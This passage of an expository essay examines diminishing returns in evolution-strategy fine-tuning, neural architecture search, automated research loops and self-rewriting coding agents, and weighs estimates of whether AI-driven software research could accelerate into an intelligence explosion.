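The networks in all three cases had the same number of weights, but they differed in whether pretraining had prepared them for the task and whether it had left room for improvement.

### Progress when every random change does harm

Random changes can also guide training that has many rounds. Evolution strategies, the family of methods that began with Rechenberg's experiments, now do this for language models. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, introduced, each round has four steps:

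1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation, so that copies above the average get positive values and copies below it get negative ones.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its value, average the results and move the original model a small distance in that direction.

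Each copy is a random modification. The final step is a directed one, because the scores predict that it will help.

Earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. The progress of a simple random search is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of weights, so 30 copies should be far too few for a network with billions. The table shows Qiu and colleagues' results on Countdown with the Qwen2.5 models, with the better of two settings for GRPO.

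| Weights | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |

The advantage of evolution strategies over reinforcement learning depends partly on how well each method is set up. In Gan and Isola's tests, PPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 14.8% with the smallest model, about the same as evolution strategies. With the 3-billion-weight model, evolution strategies were still about 20 points ahead.

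*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) recorded how many of the noisy copies beat the original in each round. At the start of training, a substantial share did. Partway through, the share fell to zero and stayed at or near it, yet the model kept improving. This happened in 7-billion-weight models learning Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, and in a 60,000-weight network learning to recognise handwritten digits.

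The fall fits the earlier evidence on room for improvement, because random changes stop helping as a single model gets better at the task, even though its number of weights never changes. The size of the losses also gives some indication of dimension. Dailey and colleagues model the score as a curved surface whose effective number of curved directions is at least twice the square of the average loss, with the loss measured in standard deviations of the copies' scores. Martin and Lenormand's estimate for organisms uses the same ratio. If the average copy scored four standard deviations below the original, there would be at least 32 such directions, so "few" probably means dozens or more.

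Evolution strategies can keep making progress even when the hit rate is zero, because they also use the scores of failed changes. In a space with so many dimensions, all the random steps have almost the same length, so they all lose roughly the same amount from overshooting. The remaining differences between their scores show which steps point partly in a good direction. The product of trials, hit rate, survival and average gain is zero in this case, but it describes a search that keeps successful changes and discards the rest.

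Averaging then removes most of the harm. With Dailey and colleagues' settings, the combined step is about an eleventh as long as the noise in a single copy. The loss from overshooting grows with the square of the step's length, so it is about 120 times smaller. Movement in the useful direction shrinks much less, because the copies' contributions add up there instead of cancelling. In the ideal case, the combined step moves about half as far in the useful direction as a typical copy moves along the same line, and a single copy is as likely to move backwards as forwards.

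Rechenberg's rule would require reducing the noise until some copies succeed. At a tenth or a quarter of the usual noise, more copies beat the original, but the model improved much more slowly. The score changes erratically over very short distances, which makes good and bad directions hard to tell apart when the steps are small. Moving only in the direction of the best copy also worked less well than averaging all 30.

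Even the averaged step moves a 7-billion-weight model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. Over 500 rounds, this irrelevant movement adds up to a drift about twice as long as the noise in a single copy. Late in training, adding that noise once clearly lowered the score, but the slow drift did not stop the model from improving, perhaps because each round corrects some of the damage from earlier ones.

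### Whether larger models need more trials

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger Qwen models needed fewer copies per round on GSM8K. The model with 0.5 billion weights needed at least 32 copies to keep improving and got worse late in training with 8 or 16. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did nearly as well with 16 copies as with 64. This is the opposite of what we would expect if complexity made this kind of search harder.

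The type of score matters too. If a task only has right and wrong answers, a few copies may all get the same result, which gives no guidance for training. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a threshold for the number of copies, below which training stalls for this reason. Rescaling the scores makes very small groups worse, because with two copies the better one always gets 1 and the other −1, whether they differed by one problem or a hundred.

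*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that evolution strategies become ineffective and unstable in large language models because the combined step hardly points in the useful direction. It proposes searching a much smaller set of directions already known to matter for the task. Dailey and colleagues agree that nearly all the movement is irrelevant but find that models tolerate it. Their models improved steadily over 500 rounds on narrow puzzles. Cognizant's summary instead describes performance that rises and then declines as training continues.

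## Diminishing returns in the search for better network architectures

Training changes a network's weights but not its architecture, which is the set of operations the network performs and how they connect. Engineers usually design the architecture by hand, but a program can also search for a good one. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides such a search into three parts: a space of possible designs, a method for choosing which ones to try, and a way to score them. The default score is the network's accuracy after full training, so each trial takes a lot of computation. The first searches took thousands of GPU-days (days of work by one specialised processor).

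### Random mutation and selection

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used a method that closely resembles biological evolution to search for networks that classify images. Every candidate network repeated two small modules, called cells, in a fixed layout. Each cell has five steps, and each step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each and adds the outputs. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to fill in the two cells, although many of them describe the same network.

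The search began with 100 random designs and then repeated four steps:

1. Pick 25 networks at random from the population and choose the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy its design with one random change, either a different operation or a different input to a step.
3. Train the new network and measure its accuracy.
4. Add it to the population and delete the oldest network.

Deleting the oldest network, even if it is the best, protects the search against lucky training results. Two networks with the same design can differ in accuracy after training, and a lucky one that stayed in the population could produce offspring for the whole run. With deletion, a design lasts only if its copies also score well when they are trained.

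Real and colleagues compared five runs each of evolution, random sampling and reinforcement learning, in which a second network learns to propose designs. Each run trained 20,000 networks, which took 450 GPUs about a week. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random sampling. Evolution reached half of its maximum accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took, but both were levelling off towards about the same accuracy.

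The best evolved design misclassified 3.34% of test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, compared with 3.41% for the best earlier design from reinforcement learning. The evolved design also worked on ImageNet, a larger collection that the search had not used, but there too it was only slightly more accurate than the earlier design, at 82.8% compared with 82.7% for networks of similar size.

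### How much the search method contributed

Li and Talwalkar tested whether elaborate search methods find better designs than random search does. They sampled designs at random and stopped training the unpromising ones early. This method had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method, and the two were also nearly equal on a text prediction task. DARTS, another leading method, did better than this version of random search. But a second version, in which all candidates shared one set of weights, beat DARTS on text and came close to it on images.

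*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared the designs found by eight search methods with the average random design from the same search space, using five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the method's designs were worse than the average random one.

One reason is that the designs in these spaces perform similarly. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS uses, and their accuracies on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%. Changing the training procedure shifted accuracy by more than three percentage points.

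Luck also affects each design's measured accuracy. When the researchers trained each of 32 designs twice with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training), accuracy shifted by 0.13 points on average and the ranking changed considerably. A rough calculation from these shifts suggests that luck accounts for a quarter to a third of the variation between designs.

The 214 designs averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If scores followed a bell curve with these values, the best of 100 random designs would score about 97.6% on average, the best of 1,000 about 97.8% and the best of 10,000 about 97.9%. Retraining the best design would also erase a quarter or more of its advantage. Searching this space therefore has steeply diminishing returns even if every candidate is a new, independent design.

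Other experiments show that a different search space or a better search method can yield larger gains. *Rethink DARTS Search Space and Renovate a New Benchmark* (2023) presents a redesigned space in which architectures vary more in accuracy. The three best methods beat random sampling by 1.3 percentage points in this space, compared with under 0.5 in earlier studies of the DARTS space.

A program that learns to predict accuracy can also save many trials. In *Accuracy Prediction with Non-neural Model for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), such a program found the best design in NAS-Bench-101, a small benchmark space, with 22 times fewer trials than random search and eight times fewer than regularised evolution. Evolution therefore needed only about a third as many trials as random search. This is notable because evolution relies on neighbouring designs having similar accuracy, and *NAS-Bench-Suite*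 (2022) found that similarity to be weakest in NAS-Bench-101 among the spaces it compared.

### Published changes to the Transformer

Human designers also propose many changes that don't help. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind most language models, and researchers have published many modifications to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many of these in one codebase and tested them on the same tasks.

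Most of the modifications didn't meaningfully improve performance. Many of those that did were small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple formula applied to each unit's output). Other helpful ones made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase that the researchers were using. The inventors of six techniques checked the researchers' versions and confirmed that they were correct, which makes faulty copying a less likely explanation for the failures.

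Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the experiment with 19 newer changes to a model with 1.2 billion weights. They trained the unchanged model three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six changes raised average accuracy on 12 tests by more than this variation, six lowered it and seven made no clear difference. But 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained, of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points.

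Between 11% and 32% of these changes helped, depending on how strict the test is, which is similar to the success rates at web companies. All 19 were directed modifications with at least one published evaluation. The noise estimate comes from only three runs, so even the two improvements that passed the strict test are less certain than their results imply.

Zhao and colleagues then tried 12 of the changes in a model with 3 billion weights. Seven that had scored above the unchanged model at the smaller size did so again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But HybridNorm, one of the two clear improvements, made training break down in all three attempts. The researchers trained the larger unchanged model only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they are. However, the smallest gain is more than four times the noise they measured at the smaller size.

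These shared tests are unusual. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), companies rarely publish which architectural ideas failed, and academic researchers often compare designs at a single small size. A published gain may therefore be weak evidence that a design will help larger models.

### ASI-Arch and the straight line

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to propose architectures, write the code and interpret the results. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ASI-Arch, which searched for improvements to DeltaNet, a linear-attention design. The computation linear attention needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in an ordinary Transformer.

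ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet on the system's measures. The researchers retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same totals of 1,773 rounds and 105 successes, so it isn't a separate confirmation of these results.

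The table shows average accuracy at the largest size. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet are designs by human researchers.

| Model | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.8% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.1% | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| Mamba2 | 56.5% | 44.6% | 51.4% |
| Five ASI-Arch designs, average | 56.5% | 45.0% | 51.6% |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.3% | 45.0% | 52.0% |

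The best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain, but the five designs averaged only 0.56. Their average gain was 0.77 points on the tests used in the search and 0.29 on new tests. Gated DeltaNet, a later design meant to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below it here, so differences of this size may not hold in another experiment. The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used up to twice as much memory.

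Xu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. They concluded that more computing reliably produces more discoveries, and in an early version of the paper they called this a scaling law for scientific discovery. One early reader suspected that the designs had succeeded only by luck.

Even if all 105 successes are real, the straight line doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because the standard that the designs had to beat never changed. If every candidate were an independent draw from a fixed distribution, the number that beat that standard would also grow in a straight line, but only about eight of the 1,773 would beat every design before them.

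The combined score of the 50 best designs rose steeply for about 400 experiments and slowed at around 900. Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to their scoring formula, which compresses large gains, and point out that the underlying test results kept improving. But the average of the top 50 would also keep rising in a search that made no use of earlier results. If scores followed a bell curve, that average would be 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean after 100 draws, 1.6 after 400, 2.0 after 900 and 2.3 after 1,773.

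Better evidence that ASI-Arch does more than sample at random comes from a comparison in which it and a general-purpose evolutionary system each made 120 attempts using the same language model. ASI-Arch reduced prediction error by 6.4%, and the other system reduced it by 0.9%. However, ASI-Arch's long run seems to have produced more variations on early designs than successive improvements on later ones. About 78% of the successful designs from after experiment 900 were direct modifications of designs from the first 900 experiments.

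### A team of AI researchers

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used a much smaller search to improve GDN2, a newer relative of DeltaNet. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra backgrounds in different scientific fields. In 80 rounds, the team trained 63 candidates with 150 million weights each and found the best one in round 68.

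A quick retrieval test, which measures how well a model finds information in a text, guided the search. The winning design scored 50.0% on it and GDN2 scored 28.9%. On the full test, where the models had to generate the answers, they scored 29.8% and 25.8%. With 1.3 billion weights, the design was still better than GDN2 overall, but mostly at different tasks. Its retrieval lead shrank to 0.4 points, while its accuracy on common-sense questions, which had been slightly below GDN2's at the smaller size, was 1.9 points higher.

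The choice of score also affected what the search found. When the researchers scored designs only on text prediction, the winning design did better on one of two prediction tests but worse on common-sense questions and retrieval.

Without the scientific backgrounds, the team's best design came in round 22 and improved the combined score about half as much. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that varied backgrounds help a search escape dead ends. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the best of 80 independent draws is equally likely to come in any round. It would come in round 68 or later 16% of the time, and by round 22 about 28%.

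### Automated loops that edit training code

Other systems edit the whole training program, including settings such as how many examples the model processes at once. In one such system, built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model over two days and found 20 changes that improved training (Fortune, 2026). Together, these changes made a larger model train 11% faster, an average of about 0.5% per change.

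The agent kept a change only if it beat the best version so far, so each of the 20 kept changes set a record. Independent draws would have set about six records, counting the original code as the first draw. Some of the 20 may have been lucky, but the result on the larger model shows that at least some were real improvements.

*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analysed the logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning results. In the first two rounds, 70% of changes helped, by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, by 0.3% on average. Counting failures as zero, the average gain per attempt fell nearly twentyfold, from about 2.5% to 0.13%. The lower success rate accounts for a factor of about 1.6, and the smaller gains for a factor of about 12. Adaptation in Lenski's bacteria also slowed mainly because each improvement brought a smaller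 gain.

Both hit rates are far above the record-breaking baseline, which assumes independent draws. Such draws would beat the original code half the time in the first round and set a new record one time in seven in the sixth.

### Best score against number of trials

Ji and Ding also ran their own loops of 100 experiments. In the ordinary loop, a language model proposed one change at a time and tested it. In the improved loop, the model proposed several changes, used similar past attempts to predict which was most likely to work, and tested only that one. The table shows how much of the total gain each loop had made by the halfway point, averaged over five runs. The baseline assumes every record brings the same gain.

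| Task | Loop | Gain after 100 experiments | Share of gain by experiment 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Ordinary | 2.10% | 86% |
| Classifying images | Improved | 2.85% | 75% |
| Forecasting | Ordinary | 40.1% | 90% |
| Forecasting | Improved | 54.0% | 67% |
| Record-breaking baseline | Independent draws | – | 84% |

The ordinary loops flattened about as quickly as expected from record-breaking, and the improved loops flattened more slowly. On a third task, training a small language model, one large early improvement largely determined the shape of the curve. The improved loop found it sooner and had made 83% of its total gain by experiment 30, compared with 46% for the ordinary loop and 72% for the baseline. A single run's curve can therefore depend heavily on when the search happens to find one good idea.

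### Four reasons for a curve to flatten

A curve of best scores can flatten because the search space is narrow, performance is near a ceiling, noise hides small improvements, or the design has become more complex. The curves look similar in all four cases, but further experiments can identify some of the causes.

Researchers can test whether the search space is too narrow by widening it. In the redesigned space for image classifiers, which was wider, the gap between good search methods and random sampling more than doubled. A search can also become narrower by repeating similar ideas. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes an automated loop that tried a broad mix of changes in roughly its first 60 rounds, but whose proposals later lost variety, a problem the paper calls mode collapse.

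If performance is near a ceiling, a better search method in the same space shouldn't help much. A better method did help in Ji and Ding's experiments, so the ordinary loops had leveled off well below the ceiling. Performance in the DARTS space looks closer to a real ceiling. The best of Yang and colleagues' 214 designs was 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the worst was 3.7 below it. If the results followed a bell curve, both would be about 2.8 from the average.

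Noise is the easiest cause to check, because researchers only have to train the same design again with different random seeds. Yang et al. and Zhao et al. both did this and found enough noise to hide or imitate many of the reported gains.

The effect of growing complexity is much harder to isolate. Ji and Ding asked language models to predict which of two changes would work. When the models gave a consistent answer, they were right 82.8% of the time early in a search but 56.9% of the time after three or more successful changes. The accumulated changes may have made the code harder to reason about, but Ji and Ding warn that later choices also differ in difficulty and in how much room is left for improvement. Showing the models the results of similar past attempts raised their accuracy on later choices to 83.5%, so the changes hadn't become inherently unpredictable.

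ASI-Arch's results are ambiguous in the same way. Xu and colleagues applied design rules from the DeltaNet search to three other architectures. The weakest, GLA, gained 2.05 points, while Mamba2 and HGRN2 gained 0.35 and 0.14. The researchers suggest that the stronger two were already heavily optimised and that the new parts may have conflicted with existing ones. The smaller gains could therefore reflect a lack of room for improvement, dependence between parts, or both.

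HybridNorm is a clearer case of a change that stopped helping as a system grew. It helped a model with 24 layers but made training break down in one with 28. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known instability in which variation in the network's signals builds up from layer to layer. But they also retried seven other changes that had outscored the unchanged model at the smaller size, and all seven still helped at the larger one. The larger model also has more and wider layers of the same kind, so although it is bigger, it doesn't clearly have more independent traits or more dependence between its parts.

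## Whether the results carry over to AI systems that improve themselves

An AI system that edits its own code chooses its changes for reasons, tests them and can undo them. The biological results assume a process that does none of this. The automated loops that edit training code are more similar, but the program that proposes their changes stays the same throughout. In a self-improving system, each change also alters the program that will propose the next one.

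### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

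1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Have a second language model read the record of a task the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
3. Let the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents learned, for example, to replace particular lines instead of whole files, and to try a task several times and pick the best solution.

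Only 51% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, so about half of the changes broke the agent's basic abilities, even though a language model had proposed each one for a reason. The 51% is not the share of changes that helped, because a working agent may score below its parent.

The researchers also tested reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a subset of the Polyglot tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

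| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most direct evidence of self-improvement, because it suggests that improved agents made better changes than the original agent did. The full system's lead on Polyglot is unlikely to be luck, since three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. However, the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each of the runs in the last two rows.

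The system improved only the code around the language model. The model's weights, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents never changed.

### Selecting for the ability to improve

An agent that scores well on programming tasks may still be bad at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' ratings with the best score that any of their descendants reached. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, which rate agents by their own scores, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.44.

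The researchers' own system rates an agent by the combined success rate of all its descendants so far. This rating's correlation with the outcome was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after the researchers left out the test results that overlapped most directly with the outcome. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for the other two systems.

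With 800 attempts at tasks, the new system raised an agent's score on 60 SWE-bench problems from 40% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, which is two fewer problems solved. The saving in computing time was clearer, since the new system used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run with 8,000 attempts and all 500 problems, a stronger starting agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4%, again with fixed weights.

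Some systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to make modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### The biological assumptions one by one

Fisher's model assumes that changes point in random directions. This assumption matters most, because even a rough idea of the right direction can cancel the effect of having many traits. In the earlier example, where a system with 1,000 traits is at distance 1 from its optimum, only 0.08% of random steps of length 0.2 help, because few move far enough toward the optimum to make up for the 0.02 lost by moving sideways.

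Now suppose something steers the steps so that the forward part averages 0.02, a tenth of the step's length. Half of the steps then help. If the forward part averages 0.04, more than 99% help, and each trial brings the system about 2% closer to the optimum. Random steps of the best size do equally well only when there are about ten traits. Yet the steered steps are badly aimed, at about 78 degrees to the direct line to the optimum. Adding more traits would not lower the share of steered steps that help, as long as the aim stayed equally good.

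Evolution also proceeds mostly by small steps, and every intermediate form has to survive. A self-improving AI can change several parts before it tests any of them, so it can replace two parts that depend on each other at the same time. But large edits still break programs more often than small ones do, so large steps are useful only if the system can predict how the parts will work together.

The simplest evolutionary models follow a single lineage that cannot go back to an earlier form with better prospects, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can return to earlier agents. The line leading to its best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored below their parents, and a search that always built on the best agent so far would probably have abandoned them. Each agent still has only one parent, so the system, like bacteria without sex, does not directly combine useful changes from separate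 branches.

Natural selection can't favour a change because of what it will make possible later. Wang and colleagues try to do this with their rating, but it relies mainly on hindsight, because the system has to produce and test some descendants before it can identify which ancestor was promising.

A computer can copy a good version of a program exactly, so software doesn't lose improvements by chance as a population does. But a noisy test can reject an improvement. Suppose a change raises an agent's true success rate from 50% to 53%, and the old and new versions each attempt 60 tasks. If every attempt is independent, the better version will score lower about a third of the time. With 500 tasks each, that falls to about one time in six.

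Orr's analysis assumed a fixed optimum. A benchmark provides a similar target, but the best code for it depends on the model that runs the code. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved an agent with OpenAI's o3-mini and more than doubled its score. When the researchers ran the same agent with either of two Claude models, it scored only about one point above the original agent. But on SWE-bench, the improvements carried over well to a newer Claude model. Replacing the model can therefore shift the optimum, creating new room for improvement but perhaps making some old improvements useless.

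Trials vary in how much time and money they take. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tested each SWE-bench agent on ten tasks, and only the most promising went on to attempt 200. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot. A trial that requires training a large language model can take months.

The biological models also assume that the source of changes doesn't get better at finding improvements. A self-improving AI system is meant to get better at this, so its progress won't necessarily slow as the share of random changes that help falls.

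### Better proposals against a falling hit rate

The hit rate is only one of the four factors that determine the speed of improvement. If it halves for proposals of a given quality, a system can keep its speed by choosing experiments well enough to double the rate again.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor for training AI models. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and computing budget, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

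The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Doubling this efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts. In McNerney and colleagues' model, a technology that improves at a typical rate needs a thousand times as many attempts to cut its cost to a tenth. That increase would take about two and a half years if the effective number of attempts doubled every three months, and almost 12 years if it doubled every 14 months.

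The models also seem to have become better at finding improvements late in a search. In the last quarter of the computing budget, 21% of attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 still improved their score, compared with 43% of those by the newer Claude Fable 5.1. If experiments were independent draws spread evenly over the budget, 25% of attempts would set a new record in that quarter, which is close to GPT-5's rate.

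However, final scores did not accelerate. Relative to the human standard, they doubled about every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026. Reaching a given score with less computing power leaves more for further experiments, but further improvements may be harder to find.

The tasks also suited AI models because each had a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by half or slightly more, though four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result. The models were worse than the experts at recognising noise. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, which Fable 5.1 rarely checked.

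The models also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a major component that was new to the research literature. Most of the more efficient attempts combined known methods. But none of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, so the tasks may not have required one. The benchmark also gave the models their research problems, so it doesn't measure how well they choose problems.

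### Returns above and below the threshold

Even if AI systems do all AI research, progress speeds up only if their research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this with a parameter *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability when cumulative research effort doubles. The analysis holds the amount of hardware constant.

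In a simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (*r* ≈ 0.63) and if it takes 1.5 times as many (*r* ≈ 1.7).

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, *r* ≈ 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, *r* ≈ 1.7 | Months |
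|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. In the first case, the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers, so progress slows. In the second case, it grows more slowly than the number of researchers, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Real progress would reach physical limits before then. At the threshold, *r* = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last and the same amount of time.

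Progress below the threshold can still be fast for a while. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as capable in under a year.

Dependence between parts could also lower *r*. In McNerney and colleagues' model, *r* equals 1/(γ*d*), where *d* is the design complexity and γ is the difficulty of improving a single component. If γ is 1, a design with independent components has an *r* of 1, which is just at the threshold, and one whose components improve in pairs has an *r* of 0.5. The model assumes random trials, but it illustrates how dependence could turn accelerating progress into slowing progress.

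Forethought cites estimates of *r* from past research, with central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's best guess, which allows for kinds of progress that these estimates miss, is roughly 1 to 4. For a period in which hardware stays constant, it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold.

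### How strong the loop is now

The example assumes that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research effort, but research may also depend on human labour, computing power for experiments, or data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies three quantities: the return to research, which plays the same role as *r*; how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable; and how much more capable AI becomes as its algorithms become more efficient. If the product is above 1, progress keeps itself accelerating. If *r* is 2 but doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only 32%, the product is about 0.8 and progress slows.

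Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the self-improvement loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, according to a rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers, but they think the effect has been growing.

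Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this calculation leaves out improvements in the choice of experiments. If these were included, the loop would sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to humans. If humans still received a third of the spending, the loop would sustain itself for only half of those values. If experiments took more than about 30% of spending, it wouldn't sustain itself for any of them.

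The result also assumes that efficiency grows as fast in leading laboratories as it did on eight small research problems. Jaffe and Sherburn call it a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such rapid growth is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries in a field first. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because spending on research rose enormously, as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

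This history still puts chips above Forethought's threshold, however. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the period. An eighteenfold fall in productivity then means that each doubling took on average about 14% more research effort than the one before, compared with 100% more at the threshold. Chips would have an *r* of about 5, close to Forethought's own estimates for hardware. If every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the research effort on chips, their progress would have accelerated.

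The disagreement is therefore partly about how much research effort additional AI capability provides and partly about how long growth can last. Thorstad notes that a model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forethought agrees that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its limits, but sees no good reason to expect those limits to be just above the level at which AI can automate research.

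A more immediate obstacle is the limited hardware for experiments. If it is already fully occupied, adding AI researchers won't allow more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Past software progress also took place while hardware was growing, so researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale. With fixed hardware, there would be no new scales to explore, and returns could diminish faster than the historical estimates suggest.

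More thinking can replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance when to stop an unpromising experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient, at 53% greater total cost, but the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

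Better algorithms can also reduce the computation that experiments need. Forethought gives a similar answer to the objection that each new model takes months to train. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to increase the computation that goes into the model tenfold. Training time would then delay acceleration but not necessarily prevent it.

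### Limits that better proposals do not remove

Some limits in the evolutionary models come from the system being improved, so they apply whether changes are random or directed. The simplest is the remaining room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already uses a processor at 50% efficiency, so no change can more than double its speed.

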